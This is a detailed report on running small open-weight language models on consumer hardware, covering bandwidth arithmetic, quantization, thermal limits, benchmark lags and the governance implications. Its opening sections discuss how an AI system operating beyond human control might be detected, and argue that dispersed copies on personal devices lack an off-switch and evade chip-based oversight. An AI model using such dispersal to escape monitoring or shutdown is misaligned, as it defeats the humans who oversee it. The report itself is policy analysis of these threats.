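# Running many small AI models on consumer and edge hardware

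## What does it mean to run AI models on dispersed consumer hardware?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. It computes this from a very large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and inference is running the trained model to produce output. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their most capable systems, called frontier models, in data centers full of specialised chips. Smaller models also run on machines people already own, such as phones, laptops and gaming desktops with a graphics card (GPU). "Dispersed" here means that these machines sit in homes and offices across the world and belong to a great many different owners.

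Most models for consumer hardware are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download and run them. In this report, a small model is one whose compressed weights fit on a single consumer device. The largest gaming GPU can hold a model with up to about 40 billion parameters.

People who study how governments might oversee AI disagree about how much these small models matter, starting with a claim about data centers.

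### The scarcity argument

Running a large model requires data-center chips, and the supply of these chips limits how many copies of the model can run at once and how fast each can run. The chips are also in large buildings that use a lot of power, so an authority that wanted to turn the copies off would know where to look.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, states the limit on copies most clearly in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). The chips used to train a frontier model can afterward run copies of it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the number of copies in the millions. If developers reach the next level of performance by using 100 times as much computation on each task, instead of training a bigger model, Ord says the same chips can run only one hundredth as many copies, or the same number at one hundredth of the speed. Amodei puts current systems at 10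 to 100 times human speed, so that slowdown would leave them at human speed or below.

There are some signs of a real chip shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes heavy users of Anthropic's Claude who, in late March 2026, used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. This is suggestive at most, since a company can have several reasons to ration a product.

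*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the usual reasons for controlling AI through chips: large numbers of them are detectable, they are easy to count, advanced training needs many of them, and few companies make them. This argument is largely about training. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) extends it to inference, drawing on interviews with security and intelligence practitioners about how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, said that a frontier-capable system needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and 72 or more for some designs. The paper concludes that frontier inference is a "structural chokepoint" because any software agent that depends on a frontier model has to send its reasoning through a small number of providers. The GPU counts are one unnamed person's estimate, but the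 conclusion would still hold if they were off by a factor of two.

### The dispersal reply

A model small enough to run on an ordinary device needs no data center, so data center capacity doesn't limit the number of copies, and the copies need not run at a known location. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that the point where regulators can exert control moves as capabilities that once required a data center become available in compact models for consumer hardware. Ansari also rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference, but bases the ratings on evidence from commercial providers and treats models on people's own machines as a gap in coverage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that it is becoming less true that only large actors have meaningful access to open-weight models. It cites the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which circulated with instructions and compressed versions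 for local use.

The most quoted estimate of how good these models are comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. In the underlying analysis, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates a lag of 6 to 12 months for a single top gaming GPU. It cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed a software engineer who called local models on hardware under $5,000 "really not that smart".

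The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a much bolder version of the reply. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090, could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human speed and the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. If so, he writes, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments resort to something like totalitarian surveillance.

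Byrnes reaches this conclusion by treating the human brain as an upper bound. He counts 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals crossing the brain's synapses per second, allows about one arithmetic operation for each, and concludes that 10¹⁴ operations per second is more than enough. He estimates that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes (GB), which is about half the memory of an RTX 4090. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for a less demanding version of the same question was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 3,000 times higher.

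The estimate is about an algorithm that nobody has invented yet, so it is not evidence of what today's language models can do on a gaming PC. In *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, Byrnes also concedes that most AI safety researchers consider the wider scenario he takes seriously extremely unlikely or already refuted.

Byrnes's answer to one objection matters even if one rejects the brain estimate. The objection is that big clusters will always run smarter AI than gaming PCs can, so the balance of power stays with cluster owners. Byrnes replies that the ability to do something like start a pandemic depends on an absolute level of capability, and that cluster owners may fail to use their advantage to protect everyone else.

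Ord's work implies that if good answers come to require enormous amounts of inference, open-weight models will matter less overall, because free weights are worth less to anyone who cannot pay for the computing. But it also implies that someone who wants high performance on only a few tasks, such as help with a biological weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each one, which makes more models good enough for that purpose. An earlier version of the report, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), adds that inference is much easier than training to spread across locations. The implications therefore depend largely on whether the concern is a large, fast workforce of AI copies or a few answers to one person.

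The closest discussion of shutting down AI on dispersed hardware is about training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "no off-switch problem" in peer-to-peer training, where a regulator has no single point of control to target. The same reasoning should apply to inference, and more strongly where each device runs a complete model independently.

### What happens when a language model answers

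A model processes text as tokens, each about a short word or part of a word. Its weights form a stack of layers, and every token passes through all the layers in order.

Suppose a user types a 300-token question. The model first processes the whole question at once, a phase called prefill. The chip fetches each layer's weights from memory and applies them to all 300 tokens together, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Prefill speed therefore depends mostly on how fast the chip can calculate.

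The model then writes the answer, a stage called decode. It produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip has to read the weights from memory again, and it does very little arithmetic with them. So the usual limit on decode speed is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory each second.

The model also needs to use the earlier text without reprocessing it for every new token. So each layer stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The layer compares each new token with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses the corresponding values. These stored keys and values are called the KV cache, which takes up memory in addition to the weights and grows with the length of the text.

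Data centers reduce the constant fetching of weights by batching, which means serving many requests in one pass. The chip fetches a layer's weights once and applies them to the next token of, for instance, fifty different conversations, though each conversation still needs its own KV cache. A phone that serves only its owner has no other users' requests to batch, so it can't reduce fetching this way.

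Three techniques help to fit capable models onto small machines:

- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that a model of 32 billion parameters shrinks from 64 GB at 16 bits to 16 GB at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy.
- Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and so, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes it, lets the smaller model inherit performance from the larger.
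- A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token, which saves reading and arithmetic but not storage, because the next token may need the others.

### The hardware

The table compares typical consumer devices with one data-center server. The figures are rounded manufacturers' specifications and US list prices at launch, except for the phone, where they are typical ranges. The server has no public list price, so its price is a rough market figure.

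| Class | Example | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | High-end model, 2025 | 12–16 GB | 60–85 GB/s | about 5 W sustained | $800–1,300 |
| Ordinary laptop | MacBook Air, M4 chip (2025) | 16 GB | 120 GB/s | about 30 W | $1,000 |
| High-end laptop | MacBook Pro, M4 Max chip (2024) | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | up to 140 W | about $5,000 |
| Gaming GPU | Nvidia RTX 5090 (2025) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | $2,000, card only |
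| Desktop with unified memory | Nvidia DGX Spark (2025) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | up to 240 W | $4,000 |
| Data-center server | Nvidia DGX B200, 8 GPUs (2024) | 1,440 GB | 64,000 GB/s in total | 14,300 W | about $500,000 |

The consumer machines may well cost more in late 2026. The software engineer in the study by Bollinger and colleagues said that memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expected this to push advanced AI further towards the cloud.

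Unified memory is a single pool shared by the processor and the graphics unit, which is why a laptop or small desktop has more room for a model than a gaming card does. The gaming card reads its smaller memory several times faster, so a buyer of consumer hardware chooses between a larger model and a smaller one that generates text more quickly. The server has both the room and the speed, and its eight GPUs exchange data fast enough to work together on one model.

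### One model per device, or one model across many

"Running AI on consumer devices" can mean two quite different things.

In single-device deployment, each machine runs a complete small model on its own. In *Intelligence Per Watt*, for example, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on Apple's M4 Max. The chip's accuracy per watt was 1.5 times worse than that of an Nvidia B200 running the same model. They sent one query at a time, so the B200 got no benefit from batching. Single-device deployment doesn't need a network, but the device's memory limits the size of the model. Adding more laptops adds more copies of the model without making any copy more capable.

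In split-model deployment, several machines each hold part of one large model. Petals, a system that researchers released in 2022, did this with BLOOM, an open-weight model of 176 billion parameters that takes up about 350 GB at 16 bits per weight. Volunteers' GPUs each held a few consecutive layers, and every token travelled over the internet from one volunteer to the next until it had passed through all the layers. Adding machines to such a system makes room for a larger model, but each hop delays every token, and a volunteer may switch off their computer halfway through an answer.

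The two arrangements also differ in who can detect them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that when a model needs several parties for each pass, others can learn from any of those parties that inference is happening. A laptop running its own model doesn't involve other parties who could reveal this.

### What the dispersal argument needs

Consumer devices can undo the limits that scarce chips impose only if four conditions hold together. First, each device must be capable enough that the model it runs, or the share it contributes to a larger one, is good enough for the intended task. Second, enough devices must exist, and whoever wants a large workforce of AI copies must be able to use them, which is a stronger requirement because the devices belong to many different people. Third, the hardware and electricity must be affordable and the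 waiting time tolerable, even though a data center has the advantage of spreading each reading of the weights over many users. Fourth, the dispersed copies must be hard to detect, or the authorities could find and stop them much as they could a data center.

These conditions are hard to meet together. Machines with 32 GB of fast memory are more capable, but there are far fewer of them. Joining machines over the internet allows a larger model, but answers are slower and more people know about it.

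## What sets the size and speed of a model on a phone, laptop or gaming GPU?

Memory capacity and memory bandwidth largely determine what a device can do with a language model. Capacity limits the model's size, and bandwidth limits how fast it generates text. Simple arithmetic on the figures in the device's specification sheet gives both limits. Quantization makes a model smaller and usually faster, but below about 4 bits per weight the loss of accuracy can be severe. On phones, heat is also a problem.

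### How much memory a model needs

For the weights, the rule is:

bytes needed = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 16 GB for its weights. The device also needs memory for the KV cache, intermediate results, the operating system and other programs.

Files labelled "4-bit" usually take up more than 4 bits per weight. Quantization programs split the weights into small groups and store a scale factor for each group, and they often keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact sizes of 23 model files. Its 4-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27.3 billion parameters, takes up 17.6 GB, or about 5.1 bits per weight. At exactly 4 bits per weight, it would take up 13.7 GB. A "4-bit"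 model with 32 billion parameters is more likely to need 17 to 20 GB than 16 GB.

In most models, the KV cache grows by a fixed amount with each token. Every layer has several parallel units called heads, and each head stores one key and one value per token. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, has 36 layers with 4 of these heads per layer. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes, so the cache grows by 2 × 36 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 73,728 bytes per token. It reaches 0.3 GB at 4,096 tokens and 1.2 GB at 16,384. The 4-bit weights take up 1.9 GB, so the cache would be as large as the model at about 26,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words.

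Some newer designs avoid much of this growth. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, most layers keep only a window of recent tokens, so the cache for 16,384 tokens takes 0.9 GB. Qiu and colleagues calculate that treating every layer as keeping the whole text would overstate the cache's size by a factor of 13.7.

### Why bandwidth limits writing speed

Because the chip reads the weights and the KV cache again for every token, a single user's speed has a ceiling:

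tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Arithmetic rarely limits decode speed. The chip does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, and a 4-bit weight is half a byte, so decode takes about 4 operations per byte of weights. The Nvidia RTX 5080 gaming card that Qiu and colleagues tested could do 118.8 trillion operations per second and copy 801 GB per second. It could therefore do about 150 operations in the time it took to copy one byte, so decode needs less than 3% of the card's arithmetic capacity.

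In prefill, all 300 tokens of a 300-token question share each reading of the weights, so the card must do about 1,200 operations per byte. That is far more than it can do in the time it takes to read a byte, so arithmetic limits the speed. On this card, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 tokens.

Real programs also spend instructions on tasks such as unpacking compressed weights, but the pattern holds. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) profiled two GPU routines used in decode, and both used about 96% of the memory bandwidth but only 22 to 29% of the compute capacity. Comparing two machines gives even clearer evidence. The RTX 5080 has 2.1 times the measured bandwidth of a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip and 8.5 times its arithmetic speed. Across the same 14 model files, Qiu and colleagues found that the card generated text 2.15 times as fast as the MacBook and processed prompts 7.2 times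 as fast.

A rough estimate of prefill speed is arithmetic speed divided by twice the number of parameters. For Qwen3.8-27B on the M4 Max, this gives 255 tokens per second, while the measured speed is 225. With a 10,000-token document, the user would wait about 50 seconds for the first word of the answer. The estimate is much less dependable on other machines. When Qiu and colleagues tested a fitted version on models not used in the fitting, its average error on the RTX 5080 was 108%.

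### The ceiling and the measured speed

The 16 GB model from the first example fits in the RTX 5090's 32 GB. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* lists the card's bandwidth as 1,792 GB per second, so the model can generate at most 1,792 ÷ 16 = 112 tokens per second. On an M4 Max laptop, with a bandwidth of 546 GB per second, the same model can generate at most 34 tokens per second.

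Most phones have too little memory for that model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up a little under 1 GB at 4 bits. A typical phone's memory bandwidth of 60 to 85 GB per second limits it to at most about 60 to 90 tokens per second.

The table compares such ceilings with measured speeds. The RTX 5090 result comes from one tester, Hessling, in *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*, and the phone results come from Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*.

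| Device | Model | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.6-27B, 5-bit | about 20 GB | 90 | 52 | Hessling |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit | 17.6 GB | 31 | 20.5 | Qiu and colleagues |
| iPhone 16 Pro | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 4-bit | under 1 GB | 60–90 | 40 cool, 24 hot | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 4-bit | under 1 GB | 60–90 | 12 at best, then 10 | Tummalapalli and colleagues |

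Chips don't reach their advertised bandwidth, which explains part of the gap. The M4 Max reached 380 GB per second in a simple copying test, and at that rate 20.5 tokens per second is about 95% of the maximum. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) ran three inference programs on an RTX 5090 and got 73 to 75% of the bandwidth ceiling from each. Together with Hessling's 58%, these results suggest that the 16 GB model would run at about 65 to 85 tokens per second on that card. The Galaxy is so far below its ceiling that the software probably limits it more than the memory does.

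Newer laptops are somewhat faster. In a community benchmark on oMLX, Qwen3-32B ran at 28.5 tokens per second on an M5 Max and used up to 17 GB of memory.

Even 20 tokens per second is faster than most people read, but it can feel very slow with reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* that the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 21,307 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. At 20 tokens per second, that would take almost 18 minutes. Long texts also slow decode because the chip has to read a larger cache. On the M4 Max, SmolLM3 fell from 170 tokens per second to 115 once the cache held 16,384 tokens.

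Speculative decoding and batching both produce more tokens from each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. Hessling hoped for 85 to 120 tokens per second from this on the RTX 5090, but every version failed on the software then available. Batching helps an owner who wants to run several tasks at once. On the M5 Max, four simultaneous requests raised total output from 28.5 to 87.8 tokens per second, although each answer came out a little more slowly.

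### Mixture of experts and models that don't fit

A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its weights, but its speed depends on how many it uses for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 34.7 billion parameters and uses about 3.5 billion of them per token. Its 4-bit file is 22.1 GB, larger than the file for Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all its weights for every token. On the same M4 Max laptop, Qiu and colleagues measured 81 tokens per second for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, about four times the speed of Qwen3.8-27B.

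OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.7 billion are active, and generated 85 tokens per second on a Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max and 128 GB of memory. Its file is 63 GB, and the model failed to run on the 64 GB laptop, though Qiu and colleagues could not confirm that memory was the reason.

The speed gain is smaller than the share of active weights suggests. By the bandwidth rule, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could reach almost 250 tokens per second on the laptop, three times its actual speed. The gap is probably because selecting and fetching many small pieces of the model is less efficient than reading it straight through, and because some of the work stays the same however many weights are active. Still, the design suits machines with a lot of fairly slow memory, such as laptops and desktops with unified memory.

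If a model is too large for a graphics card, programs such as llama.cpp can put some of its layers in the computer's main memory and run them on the CPU. Typical desktop memory delivers about 90 GB per second, a twentieth of what the RTX 5090's memory does. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits, for example, takes up 35 GB. If 30 GB stays on the card and 5 GB goes into main memory, the card needs 17 milliseconds per token to read its part and the CPU needs 56 milliseconds. This limits the speed to 14 tokens per second, compared with 51 if the whole model had fit on the card. If the computer had to read the 5 GB from a solid-state drive at 7 GB per second instead, the limit would be 1.4 tokens per second.

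Spilling weights into main memory slows a mixture of experts less, since the computer needs only some of the spilled weights for each token. AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE* cites one user's report of 44 tokens per second from a model with 35 billion parameters on a card with 16 GB. The weights alone need at least 17.5 GB at 4 bits each, so part of the model must have been in main memory. A single user's report is weak evidence for the exact speed, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

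### What fewer bits cost

A 4-bit weight can take 16 values, a 3-bit weight 8 and a 2-bit weight 4. The simplest way to quantize a model is to round each weight to the nearest available value. Better methods, such as GPTQ, run sample text through the model and adjust each layer's weights to offset the rounding errors.

At 8 bits, the loss in performance is usually negligible. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that earlier studies found 8-bit models keep their performance and 4-bit models lose only a little. There are exceptions, especially among older small models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found typical losses of 1 to 4%, but Phi-2 lost 17% on a test of sentiment in film reviews at 8 bits.

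For reasoning models, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) rates 4-bit weights as nearly lossless and 3-bit weights as risky, by which it means a loss of 3% or more. Lian and colleagues give the most useful recent figures because they also measured the length of the reasoning and the ability to use tools over several turns. These are their results with GPTQ:

| Model | Bits | Reasoning tests | General tests | Length of reasoning | Multi-turn tool use |
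|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5% | 63.7% | baseline | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 71.6% | 60.7% | +12% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 67.1% | 61.0% | +49% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 74.8% | 73.0% | baseline | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 | 74.6% | 73.0% | +4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 74.7% | 71.3% | +19% | 47.3% |

Most of the reasoning and general tests had only 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. The drop in tool use at 3 bits is much larger. At 3 bits, Qwen3-30B did worse at tool use than Qwen3-4B did at 4 bits, even though its weights needed more than five times the memory. The common advice to choose the biggest model that fits therefore doesn't always hold.

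The method matters about as much as the number of bits. Qwen3-4B's score on the reasoning tests fell to 61.2% with plain rounding at 4 bits, and to 45.7% with AWQ, another popular method, at 3 bits. The sample text matters too. Lian and colleagues raised a 3-bit Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 28% to 65% by giving GPTQ worked mathematical solutions instead of Wikipedia articles.

Reducing a model to 4 bits can also make it reason at greater length, which can cancel the gain in speed. On one set of reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits, even though the 4-bit version generated each token faster. Going below 4 bits may add little speed. On the M4 Max, shrinking Qwen3.8-27B from 17.6 GB to 9.8 GB raised its speed only from 20.5 to 24 tokens per second, so the main reason to go below 4 bits on that laptop is to fit a model in memory.

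At around 2 bits, small models need retraining to work at all. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) rounded three Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters to 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight, and all of them scored zero on five tests of mathematics and programming. Retraining restored short answers better than long derivations. *Right On Q* (2026) got better results by training 2-bit models on text they had generated themselves. With this method, Qwen3-4B scored 47% on a programming test, compared with 28% using an earlier retraining method. Larger models are less affected by 2-bit rounding. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B often got stuck in loops or hit its token limit, while the effect on Qwen3-32B was mild.

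The effect of quantization is harder to judge for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools and reading the results. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a 4-bit agent and its 16-bit original had equivalent scores on a customer-service benchmark, but the 4-bit agent called tools that did not exist about 2.5 times as often. These extra mistakes did not affect the score because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task and the agent usually recovered. They could matter a great deal in tasks where a wrong step is hard to undo.

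Other results are consistent with this but don't establish the size of the effect. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an evaluation by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit agents lost 1 to 3% on tool use but 10 to 15% on real-world applications. *QuantClaw* (2026) ran 104 agent tasks on six models and found that the loss from quantization depended heavily on the kind of task.

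Comparisons between 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a model can depend on the wording of the prompt. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested a Qwen model on twenty tasks in which a tool temporarily failed. The 4-bit version led by 50 points with one wording, and the 8-bit version led by 35 with another. The evidence is firmer for the lowest bit widths. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish and advises never running them below 3 bits for agent work.

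### Heat and battery life

Phones have no fan, so they lose heat through their glass and metal cases. When they get too hot, the operating system slows the chip down. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) notes that this slowdown can increase total battery drain, because the phone takes longer to finish the same work.

Tummalapalli and colleagues had an iPhone 16 Pro generate the same 819-token essay twenty times, with a one-second pause between essays. It reached 40 tokens per second at first, averaged 25 from the third essay on, and ended at 24. Its prompt processing speed roughly halved. The battery fell by 5% in about 11 minutes. From this they project about 400 essays per charge, or about 330,000 tokens in a little under four hours.

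The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less, from 12 tokens per second to about 10, but only with the screen off and settings chosen to limit heat. It used 7% of its battery to generate 12,900 tokens. These figures come from one phone of each kind and one small model, and the battery readings are coarse.

Heat slows a phone even when it is plugged in. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes training a model on an iPhone connected to power, where speed fell from 166 tokens per second to between 83 and 89. Half of that loss came within six minutes. Training differs from inference, but the phone has the same difficulty getting rid of heat in both.

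A phone can run a model for longer before overheating if it works more slowly from the start. In *EnerInfer* (2026), a phone that was already warm reached its temperature limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens at the default speed. At a slower, energy-saving setting, it lasted 165 seconds and generated 1,784 tokens.

Heat can slow a model's reading of a prompt more than its writing of a response. *ThermE* (2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters on a small edge chip at 48 °C. After prolonged throttling, the wait for the first token was 2.43 times as long, while the time for each later token rose by 11%. This is consistent with throttling that slows the chip's arithmetic more than its memory.

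Laptops have fans, so the battery tends to run out before heat becomes a problem. In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, a gaming laptop held a steady 132 tokens per second on battery power but used 12% of its charge in under six minutes. The paper's estimate of battery life is 2 to 3 hours, but at the measured rate a full charge would last about 45 minutes.

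## How capable are the models that fit on consumer devices?

On general benchmarks, the best models that fit on a 32 GB gaming GPU perform about as well as frontier models did 5 to 12 months earlier. Models small enough for ordinary laptops and phones are further behind. Small models are weakest at recalling facts. They do surprisingly well at software work and tool use, although there is little evidence about tasks that take hundreds of steps.

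### How Epoch AI measured the lag

Epoch AI published the comparison behind the figure of 6 to 12 months in August 2025. It first calculated the largest model that fits entirely in a gaming GPU's memory. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for everything else (a GiB is 7% more than a GB). The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090.

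Epoch AI then collected scores for the strongest open-weight models under those limits. It fitted one straight line to their best scores over time and another to those of frontier models, and took the average distance between the lines as the lag.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag | Best small model, August 2025 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months | 74% (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 85% |
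| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.3 months | 82% (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 87% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months | 53 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 69 |
| LM Arena | Which of two anonymous answers users prefer | 12.4 months | 1,382 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 1,461 |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. LM Arena scores work like chess ratings, so GPT-5's 79-point lead means that users would prefer its answer about 61% of the time.

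The lag is longest on the only measure that relies on users' judgment instead of set questions, which fits Epoch AI's warning about tuning to benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, one point above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 52% and Claude scored 77%. Tuning or a lack of general knowledge could explain the difference, but either way the GPQA Diamond score alone would be very misleading.

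Some of Epoch AI's assumptions also favour small models. It notes that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the KV cache to 15 GiB. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would shrink from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Newer designs with smaller caches would shrink less. The comparison also uses published scores without testing the 4-bit copies that would run on the card. However, it leaves out models that spill into the computer's main memory, and Epoch AI thinks including them would shorten the lag modestly.

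### Open-weight models are often far too big

Epoch AI found a much shorter lag for open-weight models of any size, not only those that fit on consumer devices. The most capable of these had trailed frontier closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

The finding uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. In simplified form:

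expected score = S(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, with a separate steepness for each benchmark. Fitting these curves to all the known scores at once makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

Anyone may download the leading open-weight models, but very few people have a computer with enough memory to run them. The software developer Willison (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights would take up 1,400 GB, enough to fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s. GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and would fill 12 of the cards.

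Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares closed, open-weight and small models on the same version of its Intelligence Index. In April 2026, the leading closed models scored 57, the best open-weight model scored 51, and the best model under 32 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, scored 42. The small model was more than twice as far behind the leading closed models as the best open-weight model.

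The open-weight lag also depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI's four-month estimate corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on the ECI, but at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at three months and the gap at 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening, but the two measures differ by about three months on the same data, so a one-month change doesn't mean much.

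### The best small models in late 2026

The company Artificial Analysis tests models independently and publishes rankings by size. Its Progress Index, like the ECI, estimates general capability from many evaluations. The table combines two of its November 2026 rankings, *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* and *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. The file sizes assume about 5 bits per weight.

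| Device | Model | Parameters | File size | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | about 1 GB | 216 |
| Phone | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7 billion | about 2.4 GB | 242 |
| Ordinary laptop, 16 GB | K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | about 4.5 GB | 263 |
| 32 GB gaming GPU | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 17.6 GB | 303 |
| 32 GB gaming GPU | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | about 21 GB | 306 |

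No model between 7 billion and 27 billion parameters ranks higher than K2 Horizon 7B, although a 16 GB laptop can fit a model larger than 7 billion. K2 Horizon 7B scores 263, slightly above two models that needed a gaming GPU or a large laptop in April 2026, Gemma 4 31B (254) and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (261). The model size needed for a given score is evidently still falling.

These rankings leave out frontier models, so comparing small models with them requires the Intelligence Index. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, August 2026) called the model "truly astonishing". The model's score of 52 matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below those of GLM-5.2 and the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the larger Qwen3.8-Max a score of 58.

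*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June. Artificial Analysis adjusted its grading slightly in August, but most models' scores changed by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best model for a gaming GPU was therefore about 8 points behind one of that summer's leading frontier models.

Results differ greatly on a later and apparently much harder version of the index. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B (Low) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model scores 16 at low reasoning effort, still twice the median for comparable models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 at maximum effort. The 41-point difference is not a reliable measure of the gap between the models because the effort settings differ and the index versions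 may differ too. Qwen would probably score higher with more reasoning, since its Progress Index score rises from 283 at low effort to 303 at the highest setting.

Still, one would expect harder tests to widen the gap somewhat, because a benchmark can't separate two models if both can do most of its tasks. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in version 5.0.2, including office work, business process automation, software engineering and scientific work in a computer terminal. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Easier tests may have made the summer's gap look smaller than it was.

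In April, Artificial Analysis gave Gemma 4 31B a score of 39, equal to that of GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. K2 Horizon 7B now ranks above Gemma on the Progress Index, so an ordinary laptop in November 2026 can perhaps run a model comparable to a weak setting of a frontier model from August 2025, a lag of up to 15 months. This estimate could easily be off by several months because it relies on two different indices and on small models that developers may have tuned. Phones must be further behind, but no score here shows by how much.

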